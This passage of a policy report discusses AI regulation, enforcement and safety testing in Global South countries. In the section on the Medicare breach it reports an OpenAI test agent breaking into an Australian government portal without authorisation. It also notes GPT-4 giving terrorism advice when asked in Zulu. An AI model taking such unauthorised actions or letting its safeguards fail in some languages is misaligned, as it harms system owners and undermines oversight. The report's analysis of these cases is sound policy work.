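The deputies also have a rival bill to consider, from February 2026. *REGULAR A INTELIGÊNCIA ARTIFICIAL SEM SUFOCAR O FUTURO* (Diniz and Garcia Redondo, 2026) describes it as concentrating on sectors where an error can kill people or deprive them of rights or essential services. This approach would need fewer inspectors, but it might miss a model that is dangerous before anyone uses it in a particular sector.

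India has chosen not to write an AI law for now. Guidelines published by its Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology in November 2025 say that existing laws can deal with most AI harms, and propose a governance group to coordinate ministries and regulators. The guidelines cover general-purpose models but rely on voluntary commitments. India does have binding rules where an existing law gives it leverage over companies. Since February 2026, online platforms have had to label synthetic media, and platforms that ignore the rules risk losing their legal protection from liability for users' posts. A foreign platform with hundreds of millions of Indian users has good reason to keep that protection.

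Nigeria's House of Representatives passed four consolidated AI bills at second reading in December 2024, and they were still pending when Okolo and Raji wrote in mid-2025. One of the bills would require risk assessments and set penalties, but it doesn't sort systems by risk. Okolo and Raji find that it also lacks the technical detail needed to govern how companies build and use AI. A frontier developer serving Nigerians therefore faces the same general laws as any other company that handles their data.

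### Institutions in form and in function

A state sometimes copies the form of a working institution without its function, which the development scholars Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock call isomorphic mimicry. Some harmless snakes deter predators because they have the coloured bands of venomous ones. Similarly, a ministry can gain money and respect by creating an agency that looks like a successful one abroad, whether or not the agency does its job.

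*Building State Capability* (2017) explains why laws can go unenforced for decades. Donors and international bodies can check that a law exists more easily than whether it is enforced, so they reward governments for passing it. Officials then have little reason to do the slower work of learning to enforce it. Reformers can make things worse by giving a new organisation more work than it can handle, which the book calls premature load bearing. An AI office with six staff and 46 kinds of system to inspect might collect forms without ever examining a product.

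It would be unfair to call every unimplemented AI strategy mimicry, because a strategy is a plan and some are only a year or two old. Showing mimicry would require evidence that a government had borrowed the form, that the function had failed to develop after a reasonable time, and that the government was still being rewarded for the form. The Global Center on AI Governance's low implementation figures for the Global South are consistent with mimicry, as are readiness rankings that score governments higher for having a strategy. But nobody has tracked a set of strategies for long enough to show that function isn't developing.

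Okolo and Raji note that the African Union's AI strategy shares some language with the EU's AI Act but sorts risks differently, with a separate category for environmental harms such as electronic waste and pressure on water supplies. A Kenyan bill from 2023 comes closer to imitation. It would create a professional society for robotics and AI and require licences, and critics complained that it had no effective means of enforcement.

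Vietnam will be a better test in a few years. *Vietnam’s New AI Law Balances Innovation Push With Tight State Control* (Le, 2026) reports that the law draws on the EU's and that officials drafted it in three months. An industry group complained that it had too little time to analyse the text. A decree, a list and a planned online portal have followed within months, which suggests that the law is meant to do more than make Vietnam look modern. By 2028, researchers should be able to count the systems the ministry has reclassified or suspended and check whether any belonged to a large foreign company.

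Brazil shows that a regulator can change how a major AI developer treats its training data without an AI law. In July 2024 the ANPD, the national data protection authority, used the general data protection law to order Meta to stop training its AI models on Brazilians' posts, and threatened a fine of 50,000 reais a day. Meta suspended some of its AI features in the country. The agency lifted the order at the end of August, after the company agreed to tell users what it was doing and make it easier for them to refuse.

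### Nigeria's penalties against Meta

In 2021 WhatsApp, which is owned by Meta, changed its privacy policy. Nigeria's Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission opened an investigation that May and worked on it for 38 months with the country's data protection authority. In July 2024 the commission fined Meta $220 million and ordered it to pay another $35,000 towards the cost of the investigation.

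The commission combined the Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Act of 2018 with the data protection regulation of 2019. This let it count poor privacy terms as unfair treatment of consumers by a dominant company. The commission found that Meta had shared Nigerians' data without proper consent, had given them weaker protection than it gave users in comparable places, and had abused its dominant position by making them accept the policy.

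Meta appealed to the Competition and Consumer Protection Tribunal, which upheld the penalty in April 2025 and gave the company 60 days to pay. Nigeria's advertising regulator had imposed a separate penalty of $37.5 million over unapproved advertisements, and its data protection commission had imposed another of $32.8 million under the Data Protection Act of 2023. The three penalties came to about $290 million.

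Meta objected especially to the data protection commission's conditions, which included a requirement to seek approval before moving Nigerians' data abroad. It told a court that it might have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from the country. The competition commission replied that leaving would not cancel its penalty. In October 2025 lawyers for Meta and the data protection commission told a judge in Abuja that they had agreed to settle.

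The case is good evidence that a Global South regulator can investigate one of the world's largest companies and win before a tribunal. Nigeria's size helped, because Meta stood to lose tens of millions of users and many advertisers there. A country with a million people could make the same legal argument but would have much less leverage over Meta.

A 38-month investigation is a more serious problem for advanced AI, because the frontier moved from GPT-4 to Gemini 3 Pro in less time. An investigation that long could end with a well-reasoned order about a model no longer in use. The violations also concerned data and market power, so the commission could establish them from privacy policies, company documents and answers to its questions. Neither law was written for the technical question of whether a model can help someone attack a power grid.

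### Kenya's action against Worldcoin

Worldcoin, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, scans people's irises to give them digital proof that they are human, not AI. Its operator, the American company Tools for Humanity, signed up more than 350,000 Kenyans, offering each person about $50 in cryptocurrency.

Kenya's data protection commissioner told the company to stop collecting this data in May 2023. The scanning continued, and large crowds queued in Nairobi after the project's worldwide launch in July. On 2 August the interior minister suspended the project. Police raided a warehouse and took equipment, and the commissioner obtained a court order to preserve the data. A parliamentary committee recommended further action, but in June 2024 the police closed their investigation without charges.

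The decisive ruling came on 5 May 2025, in a case brought by the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan civil society organisation. The High Court found that the company had broken the Data Protection Act of 2019 by failing to carry out an adequate impact assessment and by using the cryptocurrency to induce people to consent. The judge ordered the company to delete the biometric data within seven days under the commissioner's supervision, and barred it from collecting more without a proper assessment and valid consent.

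The ruling included no fine, and a fine would hardly have mattered, because Kenyan law caps fines at 5 million shillings (about $39,000) or 1% of annual turnover, whichever is *lower*. The power to stop the scanning mattered much more. It worked because Worldcoin needed machines and staff in Kenyan shopping centres, where police could find them. If a chatbot runs on servers abroad, Kenyan police have no equipment to seize.

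Deletion is also hard to supervise from Nairobi. An inspector can ask for server logs and a signed statement, but needs technical help to find copies in backups or held by contractors. If a company has already trained a model on the data, deleting the images does not remove what the model learned from them.

Kenya's institutions did slowly correct one another. The commissioner's first instruction failed, the ministry stopped the scanning, and a private organisation obtained an order to delete the data two years after the commissioner first intervened. Countries with weak courts, or with governments that harass civil society groups, would probably not have got that far. Anyone funding regulators should therefore consider funding public-interest lawyers as well.

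### When the developer's government objects

A state that enforces rules against American companies may also face pressure from the US government. In July 2026 the United States announced a 25% tariff on certain Brazilian goods after an inquiry into digital trade and electronic payments. The Rio Times' *Brazil's Big Tech Bill Awaits House Vote* (2026) reports that 20 Republican members of Congress then asked the US trade representative to raise Brazil's proposed competition rules for large platforms in trade talks. The tariff announcement had not mentioned those rules.

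Brazilian deputies passed the rules for big tech companies anyway on 3 December, but the Senate has not yet voted. According to The Rio Times' *Brazil’s Lower House Passes Big Tech Bill* (2026), the bill would create a digital markets unit inside Cade, Brazil's competition authority, which could impose special duties on companies earning more than 50 billion reais worldwide or 5 billion in Brazil. Veja's *Câmara aprova regulação econômica das big techs* adds that these companies would need an office and a representative in the country. A much smaller economy that depends on exports to the United States might have given way, or never introduced the bill.

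### Cheaper ways to enforce

A government has the most control over a company when it is the company's customer. Its contract can require notice of model changes, access for testing, prompt reports of failures and a named person who answers complaints. If the seller breaks these terms, the government can withhold payment without going to a foreign court. If it holds back 10% of a $2 million contract until the product passes an annual review, the seller risks losing $200,000, about 26 times Vietnam's maximum fine for the digital technology industry.

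Procurement only covers what the state buys, so it does nothing about a free chatbot or a scammer's open-weight model. A frontier developer may also refuse to negotiate its standard terms with a small ministry, though buying jointly with other countries would help. LaForge (2024), in *The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance*, suggests that countries could pool AI resources much as Gavi, the vaccine alliance, buys vaccines for many countries at once.

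Governments can also work through existing sector regulators, which already have power over the local organisations that use AI. A central bank can tell a local bank to stop using a model for loans, even though it can't inspect the model's developer in San Francisco. Vietnam's decree avoids some duplicate work by accepting test results and certificates that a product already has under other laws, so companies need to fill only the gaps. This saves staff time if a medical device inspector has checked the software, but if the inspector checked only the hardware, it hides the fact that the software went unchecked.

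Vietnam also makes it easier for victims to claim compensation. When a high-risk system causes damage even though everyone followed the rules, the deployer normally has to compensate the victim and may then seek repayment from the provider or developer. A patient can sue a hospital in Hanoi much more easily than a company in California. But the hospital must then pursue the company itself, and if its contract gives it no right to repayment, a Vietnamese public service pays for a foreign company's mistake. The rule therefore works best when procurement contracts include that right.

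An AI regulator could save even more work through reliance, which means giving weight to a trusted foreign regulator's findings while keeping the final decision. Medicines regulators in many poorer countries already do this. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A regulator in Ghana could require developers that sell to public bodies to share what they told the AI Office. Its own staff could then check what the AI Office is unlikely to examine, such as how the model answers in Twi.

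Relying on a foreign regulator's findings works only if that regulator does its job and the company agrees to share confidential files. Vietnam's law encourages international recognition of conformity assessments, but officials would have to negotiate each arrangement. They would also need at least one person who can understand a foreign finding and notice when it doesn't apply.

Neighbouring countries could also enforce AI law together. COMESA, a trade bloc of 21 African states, already has a competition authority that rules on cross-border mergers and can fine companies. A similar body for AI could employ engineers whom no single member could afford, and a company would find it harder to abandon the whole bloc than one country. The African Union's AI strategy doesn't create such a body. Okolo and Raji describe the strategy as non-binding guidance that could lead to a binding regional instrument.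 Governments would first have to give up some control, and a regional body might be slow to act against a company that one of its members was trying to attract.

### Should poorer countries borrow European rules?

LaForge cites a review of nearly 500 AI policies, standards and guidelines from 2011 to 2023. Two-thirds came from the United States, Europe or China, and only 7% from Latin America and Africa. A legal drafter in a poorer country will therefore often start from a foreign text, most likely the EU's AI Act.

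Okolo and Raji describe critics who worry that European rules assume social norms, economies and enforcement capacity different from those in the Global South. LaForge argues that licensing schemes and heavy reporting duties might suit Brussels but could hold back start-ups in Nairobi and delay useful tools. He thinks developing countries worry more about missing the benefits of AI than about its misuse. A foreign company with a large compliance department can fill in another form quite easily, but a local firm with five employees may give up, leaving the country more dependent on foreign suppliers.

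Legal powers copied from another country can also become dangerous under a different political system. LaForge warns that intrusive monitoring bodies could threaten human rights. According to Le, two lawyers pointed out that the prohibitions in Vietnam's law are broader than the EU's and give local authorities extensive and flexible enforcement powers. Authorities could use a ban on falsified content that threatens public order to stop an election deepfake or to punish a satirist.

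Supporters of borrowing can reply that expert drafters are scarce and that Europe has already paid for years of their work. A large developer has already prepared documents for European officials, so asking for the same ones adds little to its costs. A country's own form would take longer to design, and a company might decide a small market wasn't worth the extra work.

This reply is strongest for the parts of a law that a country can adopt without many staff. Definitions, documentation templates and incident report forms are easy to copy, and using them makes it easier to compare findings with other regulators. The reply is weaker for a duty to have certified assessors inspect every high-risk product before sale, because a country without assessors must either delay the product or pretend that someone has checked it. Members of the Vietnamese National Assembly's science committee saw part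 of this problem and, CafeF reports, wanted fewer requirements before a product's release and more checking afterwards, partly to reduce costs.

Older research on laws borrowed from other countries suggests that adapting a law matters more than where it came from. *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect* (2003), by Daniel Berkowitz, Katharina Pistor and Jean-François Richard, compared 49 countries and found that legal institutions worked better where a country had developed its own laws, adapted foreign laws to local conditions, or had a population already familiar with the foreign laws. The study covered whole legal systems and predates modern AI, so it can't show which clauses of the AI Act would work in Ghana. But it does give a government reason to let the people who will enforce a borrowed rule, such as hospital inspectors or bank supervisors, try it on a real product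 before parliament votes.

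## Testing AI systems and responding to serious incidents

Hospital inspectors and bank supervisors need to know what an AI product does before they can apply a rule to it. The cheapest way to find out is to accept a foreign test result. Several rich countries have AI safety institutes, and frontier developers evaluate their own models before release. But a test result is a good guide only where people will use the system in conditions similar to those of the test, and conditions in a rural Rwandan clinic are very different from those in a London laboratory.

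### Why a result may not carry over

Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations*, call this mismatch the portability gap. They draw on two older ideas about software: the "framing trap" of testing a program's answers while ignoring the people and equipment around it, and the "portability trap" of assuming that a program that works in one society will work in another.

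In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million plan to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary care clinics in Rwanda and other African countries. According to Ireri and colleagues, only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity. The region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, about a third of what the World Health Organization considers necessary for universal coverage.

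The shortage of staff matters because clinicians help make the AI safe by checking its advice. Suppose a tool gives dangerous advice to 2% of patients in a foreign trial. Doctors there review every answer and catch nine errors in ten, so dangerous advice reaches 0.2% of patients. In a busy rural clinic, a nurse has time to review only one answer in five. Even if she is just as good at spotting errors, dangerous advice reaches 1.64% of patients, about eight times as many. If the model also makes twice as many errors because patients describe their symptoms in a language it handles badly, the figure rises to 3.28%. The foreign trial's result would not reflect the reduced review or the additional errors.

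A model's safeguards can also be weaker in some languages. *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, 2025) cites a case in which OpenAI's GPT-4 gave advice on committing terrorism to someone who asked in Zulu. GPT-4 is an old model, but the UN panel's more recent findings support the same conclusion.

A failure also does more damage where there is no substitute. Ireri and colleagues separate infrastructure that people need directly, such as water, from infrastructure that other systems depend on. Electricity belongs to both groups, and fewer than half of Africans have a supply that works most or all of the time. A hospital with a generator, paper records and spare staff can switch off a faulty AI system for a week, but a clinic that adopted the system because it had too few staff may have to close.

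Ireri and colleagues argue that African doctors, who have always learned from foreign textbooks, adjust as they treat local patients, while a model may not adjust unless somebody retrains and retests it. They expect similar gaps in other regions, but their evidence comes from Africa.

### What counts as a severe risk

Nobody can test every product in every setting, so Ireri and colleagues want evaluators to start with harms that could overwhelm a country. They compare several existing definitions of such harm before proposing their own.

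| Who set the threshold | Deaths or grave injuries | Economic loss |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| California (SB-53) | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
| New York (RAISE Act) | 100 or more | At least $1 billion |
| Ireri and colleagues | Thousands over months, or hundreds within weeks | 5% of the country's GDP |

The developers' figures make little sense for a small economy. A $200 billion loss would be about 6% of Britain's annual output, and Britain could borrow to cover much of it. The same loss would be about 150% of Kenya's annual output of roughly $130 billion. A threshold of 5% of annual output is $6.5 billion in Kenya and about $41 million in São Tomé and Príncipe, the smallest economy in Africa.

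The relative threshold is lower than California's $1 billion only where GDP is under $20 billion, so in Kenya a loss would have to be more than six times as large as in California to count. The threshold for deaths doesn't change with population. In São Tomé and Príncipe, which has about 230,000 people, 2,000 deaths would be nearly 1% of the population.

Ireri and colleagues divide the causes of a severe harm into three parts. The hazard is the source of danger, the vulnerability is a weakness that lets it do damage, and the exposure is how much of society it can reach. Their example is the malaria eradication campaign that the World Health Organization began in 1955. The hazard was the same everywhere, but much of Africa had weak health services and very many people at risk, and a method that had worked elsewhere failed there. The organisers had concentrated on the hazard and made few changes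 for local conditions.

A severe AI risk must also meet two conditions. The first is amplification, meaning that the harm would not have reached the threshold without frontier AI. If a bank's old software would have failed just as badly, the failure doesn't count. The second is that the harm must be sudden, because a country can usually cope better with harm that builds up slowly. A thousand deaths spread over a decade would be a social harm of AI that calls for different methods.

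These conditions help a small team choose its work, but they exclude much of what longtermists fear. A government that used AI to tighten its control over fifteen years would not meet the suddenness condition, even if nobody could ever remove it. Ireri and colleagues also chose 5% of GDP because a country could probably recover from such a loss, whereas an existential catastrophe is by definition permanent. They acknowledge that a method based on how AI worsens existing dangers will tend to miss entirely new ones.

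### From a danger to a test

Evaluators next need a threat model, a structured account of how a particular harm could happen. Ireri and colleagues match methods to conditions common in Africa.

| Local condition | Method | What researchers do |
|---|---|---|
| Small budget | Reference class forecasting, with scenario planning | Look up how similar past events turned out and adjust for what AI changes, then try a policy against several possible futures |
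| Few people online | Scenario planning | Trace indirect routes, such as AI-written rumours that spread by radio or text message |
| Few technical experts | Structured expert elicitation | Ask AI specialists what a model can do and local specialists what would follow, giving more weight to people who did well on questions with known answers |
| Weak state | System-theoretic process analysis | Map who controls each step of a process and how that control could fail |
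| Armed conflict | Hybrid threat modelling | Combine several methods and include local grievances and armed groups |

Each method has a weakness. Past events are a poor guide to a new technology, and an expert panel's estimates depend on who counts as an expert. System-theoretic analysis takes a lot of work and needs someone who knows the system well, so it may be hardest for the weak states Ireri and colleagues recommend it for. But it does lead to useful advice. For example, if power cuts or a slow connection could stop a supervisor from intervening, engineers should build a system that stops safely without one.

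Ireri and colleagues recommend free testing tools such as Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute built for writing and repeating evaluations. A team with little money can use a small, cheap model to sort through most cases and send only the difficult ones to an expensive frontier model. Teams can also compress an open-weight model to run on ordinary hardware, although the compressed copy may behave differently from the version a hospital uses.

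Where local data are scarce, a frontier model can write realistic test cases, but a model that misunderstands Nairobi street slang will probably also write it badly. A careful local study may also finish too late, after the ministry has signed the contract or the developer has replaced the model, while a faster study has to rely on rough substitutes for local conditions.

Ireri and colleagues propose this framework but don't report running an evaluation with it, so their paper can't show whether it finds dangers that existing tests miss.

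### An AI agent in a mobile-money system

In a hypothetical country with Kenya's GDP, most adults pay by phone. The company that runs the payment system puts an AI agent, a model that can act as well as answer questions, in charge of its complaints desk. The agent can reverse mistaken payments and freeze accounts that look fraudulent. Apart from GDP, the numbers in this example are invented.

The harm threshold is hundreds of deaths within weeks or $6.5 billion in damage, which is about 18 days of the country's output. If a complete shutdown of the payment system stopped a third of all economic activity, it would have to last 55 days to reach the threshold. A shorter failure could reach it only by causing lasting damage, such as bank failures. A ten-day shutdown would cost about $1.2 billion and would not count as severe, though it would still worry any central bank governor. The threshold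 is useful for deciding which dangers deserve national attention, but it is far too high for deciding whether to switch the agent on, so the testers also set an alarm level at a tenth of it, $650 million.

They suspect that the agent might mistake a wave of genuine complaints for fraud and freeze the accounts of everyone involved. The network is unreliable, few staff work at night, and most people keep little cash. The exposed parts of the economy include:

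- customers' wages and savings
- the kiosks that exchange cash for phone money
- shops that restock every morning with the previous day's takings
- clinics, pharmacies and prepaid electricity meters that take payment by phone
- the banks that hold the money behind customers' balances
- pensions and emergency relief that the government pays by phone

The first test takes two people about a month. They write 300 complaints in the mixture of Swahili and English that customers use, translate each into standard English, and give both versions to the agent with made-up accounts. Some cases include a delayed confirmation or a supervisor who does not reply. A small model marks the clear answers, and the two testers read the rest. They also run the cases through the company's old fraud software, because the amplification condition requires them to show that the AI makes things worse.

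If the agent freezes the accounts of 6 out of 300 innocent customers in mixed language and none in standard English, the testers have found a problem that a test in English would have missed. If it makes no mistakes in 300 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level (for n trials without a failure, the upper limit is about 3/n). An agent with that failure rate that handles 200,000 complaints a day could be freezing the accounts of 2,000 innocent customers daily. A cheap test of this size can therefore justify rejecting a system, but it can't establish that the system is safe.

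The second test needs the company's help and takes several months. Engineers build a copy of the payment system with a million simulated customers and let the agent run it for several simulated weeks. They cut the power, slow the network and suddenly send a large number of false fraud reports. The real night shift then tries to stop the agent and restore the accounts, while someone from the central bank watches. The testers record how much money the agent froze, how long the staff took to stop it, and whether clinics could still buy medicine. They compare the estimated losses with the $650 million alarm level.

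Before either result is in, the company can stop the agent from freezing more than, say, 100 accounts an hour without human approval. This limit works even if the supervisor's connection is down, and it costs almost nothing.

### Does local testing repeat foreign work?

Governments in the Global South might reasonably question paying to test a model that Britain and the United States have already examined. Part of Ireri and colleagues' own paper supports this doubt. They looked for kinds of misalignment, meaning failures of a model to follow human intentions, that would be unique to Africa, and found none. Developers everywhere use the same mathematics and similar designs. A model that has learned to exploit loopholes in its instructions will do so wherever it is used.

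A small country would therefore waste effort by repeating a long foreign evaluation of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. Its officials would do better to read the foreign report, if they can get it. But Ireri and colleagues add that unfamiliar conditions may expose faults that other tests missed. The foreign testers examined the model but probably not the payment system, the night shift or the mixed-language complaints, so testing these adds information and repeats very little.

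A laboratory in London can hire Swahili speakers to test AI systems, and members of the international network of safety institutes, including Kenya, have already run joint tests in several languages. For language alone, a country may need only to supply good test cases. Tests like the second one in the mobile-money example are harder to run from abroad because they require confidential company records, local staff, and somebody with authority in the country to act on the results.

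### Three ways to organise testing

Titles and memberships are a poor guide to which countries can test AI systems and respond to serious incidents. In August 2025, Segun and colleagues listed Australia among the countries with an AI safety institute, but its institute didn't open until early 2026. Kenya had a seat in the international network of these institutes without having one. India announced a national institute in January 2025, with the work shared among universities and other partners, but the announcement doesn't show that the institute can examine a frontier model. Singapore based its institute at Nanyang Technological University.

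| Design | Main advantage | Main weakness | Access needed from developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| National institute | Works directly with the country's ministries and regulators | Needs specialists whom a small country may not have | Early access to new models, confidential test results, and notice of changes |
| Regional institute | Shares staff and negotiates for many countries | Usually can't order a product off the market | The same access under one agreement, with permission to share findings among members |
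| University hub under contract | Can start quickly with existing researchers | Has no legal powers and may depend on grants | Permission to run safety tests, a fixed version of the model, and enough use to repeat a test |

Testers need access from developers as much as they need staff. With an ordinary customer account, they can study how a released model behaves, but the developer may close the account when it notices attempts to provoke dangerous answers. Testers also need the model to stay the same long enough to repeat a result. To find out what a model could do if its safeguards failed, they need to test a version without them, and developers usually allow only a few trusted bodies to do that. A university could start with open-weight models, which it can test without permission.

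India or Brazil could support a national institute and offer developers a large market in return for access, but Fiji could do neither. Wiaterek and colleagues favour a regional approach for Africa, partly because published plans for national AI governance often take 12 to 24 months or more. They would start with the Africa AI Council, which African leaders endorsed in Kigali in April 2025. Smart Africa, an alliance of 40 countries, set up the council to help the continent build an AI economy.

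Under their plan, the Council would first gather existing African experts into a temporary working group. The group would develop a common position on AI risks, advise the Council and represent it abroad. It would then be replaced by a permanent task force that checks whether AI models used in Africa meet its safety standards and studies how AI risks could develop in particular countries. As countries built their own units, the task force would become a forum where they exchange findings.

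A working group is quick and cheap to set up, but the Council may be poorly suited to hosting one. Wiaterek and colleagues themselves expect it to avoid favouring heavy regulation, because its main purpose is to encourage innovation. If the group found a serious fault in a major investor's product, it would be reporting to an organisation that wanted the investment. The group would need the right to publish without the Council's approval.

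Segun and colleagues want an African AI safety institute as one part of a five-point agenda:

- Governments base AI safety policy on human rights, with strong legal safeguards and a say for the communities that AI affects.
- A continental institute tests locally developed models, studies risks and seeks enough computing power to evaluate frontier models.
- Schools, universities and civil society groups teach people what AI can do and how to recognise false content.
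- An early warning system looks for deepfakes and organised disinformation, and researchers build tests in at least 25 African languages.
- The African Union holds an annual forum on AI safety for at least ten years, publishes a yearly report on risks and incidents, and negotiates with technology companies on behalf of its members.

The language tests would be useful under any of the three designs, and the forum could get access to models that no single country could get alone. The early warning system is riskier because it would monitor social media, messages and radio broadcasts, and a government could use the same equipment to find its critics, which would defeat the agenda's first point. The system also focuses on false content and manipulation, so it would probably miss a payment system that was freezing innocent customers' accounts.

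Wiaterek and colleagues name three African groups on which the task force could build a university hub: Action Lab Africa, the ILINA Program and the Wits MIND Institute. A regulator could pay such a group to test one product, and give the group legal protection and access to the company's records. But Ireri and colleagues, in a paper led by ILINA researchers, also suggest that African researchers seek computing grants from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A hub that depended on those grants might hesitate to publish bad news about either company.

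Abungu, who belongs to ILINA, helped write all three proposals, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent studies would be.

For most small countries, the university hub looks like the best place to start, with a regional body negotiating access to models. At least one official must still be able to understand the results and have the authority to delay a purchase. A larger country can start the same way and turn the hub into a national institute if the work proves useful.

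### Who hears about an incident

Even good testers will miss some faults, so someone must handle failures after release. Most governments already have a body that could do part of this work, a national computer incident response team, which receives reports of attacks, warns other organisations, helps victims contain the damage and contacts similar teams abroad. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN's agency for digital technology, counted 139 countries with an active team in 2024, though the teams' abilities vary widely. Segun and colleagues note that such teams exist in Africa and that 39 of its 54 countries have laws on cybersecurity or cybercrime.

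These teams know how to trace an intruder and restore a server, but they usually can't examine a foreign developer's model. Many AI failures also involve no intrusion. The tuberculosis tool described earlier could miss cases while every computer in the clinic worked normally, and the response team might never hear of it.

Important events are also hard to pick out from routine ones. Segun and colleagues report that Kenya recorded about 840 million cyber threats in the last three months of 2024, or more than 9 million a day. Most of these must be automatic alerts, and one AI agent behaving strangely could easily go unnoticed among them.

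A team could learn of an AI incident from the organisation that uses the system, its customers, a foreign government or the developer. That organisation may not realise that AI caused the problem, and customers see only their own part of it. The developer often has the best records, because the model runs on its servers. Developers' incident reports to the EU's AI Office would reach Ghana's government only if the Office or the company passed them on.

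### The Medicare breach

Australia's experience in 2026 shows how much even a rich country can depend on an AI developer to report an incident. An OpenAI agent got into an online portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament.

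OpenAI had asked the agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, to research medical spending as part of an internal test. Early on 19 June, after failing to get private data from another agency, it gained unauthorised access to the portal and retrieved some non-public information. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, this included aggregate statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

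The government's own systems did not detect the intrusion. OpenAI found it while reviewing billions of past runs and had recorded it by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address where the public can report security problems.

| Period | Length |
|---|---|
| From the intrusion to OpenAI's internal record | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to the email | At least 29 days |
| From the email to a member of staff reading it | About 36 hours |
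| From reading it to taking the portal offline | About 4 days |

The portal was therefore vulnerable for 88 days after the intrusion, and the government did not know about the intrusion for the first 83. According to ITPro, OpenAI attributed the gap between its discovery and the email to "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking was reasonable, since a mistaken warning would have wasted the agency's time, but OpenAI could have sent a provisional warning in August and the details later.

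The government was also slow to respond. The agency that runs Medicare rated the incident as low impact. Nine days passed before anyone told the prime minister's office or Australia's AI Safety Institute. An adviser then asked for the institute to be involved, partly because "we will get asked when they were advised". A 2024 audit, *Management of cyber security incidents*, had already found that the agency was not well placed to recover from a significant attack.

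Officials also needed OpenAI to explain what had happened. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that Katy Gallagher, the responsible minister, said the government was not confident it knew what the agent had been doing until a technical briefing with the company on 22 September. The government could read its own logs, but OpenAI had the records of the agent's instructions and the steps it took.

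The damage was small. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles described the information as "not particularly sensitive" and was more worried that the agent had broken in without anyone asking it to. Australia's prime minister could complain directly to OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, and expect an answer. The leader of a small island state might find that harder.

None of the three testing designs would have prevented this breach. Australia had not bought the agent, and OpenAI had not released it, so no local tester could have examined it and no purchase contract could have required a report. According to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that they currently decide whether to notify.

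On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review and said that reporting of AI incidents would become mandatory. However, the review recommended only that the government "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting, according to a quotation in *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) from Bot Mutiny, a blog that follows such incidents. Albanese also promised a regulator that could evaluate models independently and impose large penalties. His government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

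### What a poorer country can arrange now

A country that lacks Australia's influence can still make itself easier to warn by giving the main developers one address for urgent reports, with a named officer on duty at all hours. Australia had an address, but its staff checked the inbox only once a day. The duty officer needs a short list of people to call, including someone who can order a public system to be taken offline at a weekend.

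The response team can also ask banks, hospitals and phone companies to report serious AI failures even when nobody has broken into a computer. Each report should state which model was involved, when it last changed, who can switch it off and whether the service can run without it. If three hospitals report similar errors in the same week, the team may spot a faulty update before the developer says anything.

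Neighbouring governments can share these reports, and the African Union forum that Segun and colleagues propose could ask developers to warn every member at once. These warnings would be voluntary unless governments required them by law, and a company might still hesitate to admit a fault to dozens of governments. Countries that host frontier developers could help more by requiring them to notify any foreign government whose systems their AI agents enter.

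Ordinary computer security would also prevent some incidents. In May 2026, Australia's Department of Home Affairs told government agencies that they did not need the most advanced AI models to stay protected and urged them to fix long-neglected security basics instead, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. A poorer country can follow the same advice without waiting for a safety institute, starting with old public websites that nobody has checked for years.

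## Institutions that represent future generations

A minister who has old public websites repaired gets little credit, because voters don't notice attacks that never happen. Work that brings benefits only after the next election is even harder to defend. Some countries have tried to correct for this by writing future generations into the constitution, appointing a commissioner to speak for them, or asking a parliamentary committee to look further ahead. Governments designed most of these measures to protect forests, rivers and public money, so it is unclear how useful they would be against AI.

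### Why governments look only a few years ahead

In *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, the philosophers John and MacAskill blame short-sighted policy on what officials know, what they care about and what their institutions reward. Elected officials usually plan two to five years ahead. Voters can see how the economy did last year but know little about how a policy will turn out in twenty years, so politicians seeking re-election favor policies with benefits that people will notice soon and costs that come later. Even a government that cares about the future cannot guarantee that its successor will keep its promises, and citizens who expect the next government to raid a long-term fund have little reason to pay into it now.

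In poorer countries, donors often add a short funding cycle of their own. Suppose a foundation pays for three AI inspectors for three years. The ministry spends the first year hiring them and the second training them, and they start to find faults in the third, just as the money runs out. The foundation wants results after eighteen months, so the ministry publishes guidelines, which it can finish in time. The country ends up with guidelines but no inspectors, even though nobody acted in bad faith.

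Future people can't vote, sue or complain to the press about decisions made today. Schmidt and Barrett (2023) argue in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism*, that concern for future people should guide institutions at least as much as individuals. States have far more money and power than any donor, and their institutions tend to last because past decisions limit later ones. Schmidt and Barrett think good institutions can plausibly improve lives over the next few thousand years, if humanity survives. They find it harder to show that such institutions matter over millions of years, because that would require more disputed assumptions about population ethics and the risk of extinction.

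### Constitutional clauses and the courts

Araujo and Koessler (2021), in *The Rise of the Constitutional Protection of Future Generations*, found that 81 of 196 constitutions (41%) mentioned future generations. According to a shorter account published under the same title on Verfassungsblog (2022), most of the older references were in preambles, next to words such as "liberty" and "posterity". Since about 1990, drafters have more often written duties that bind the state, mainly on the environment, natural resources and public finance. A large share of African countries have such clauses. Many of these countries wrote new constitutions late in the twentieth century and borrowed from human rights treaties, sometimes with encouragement from donors.

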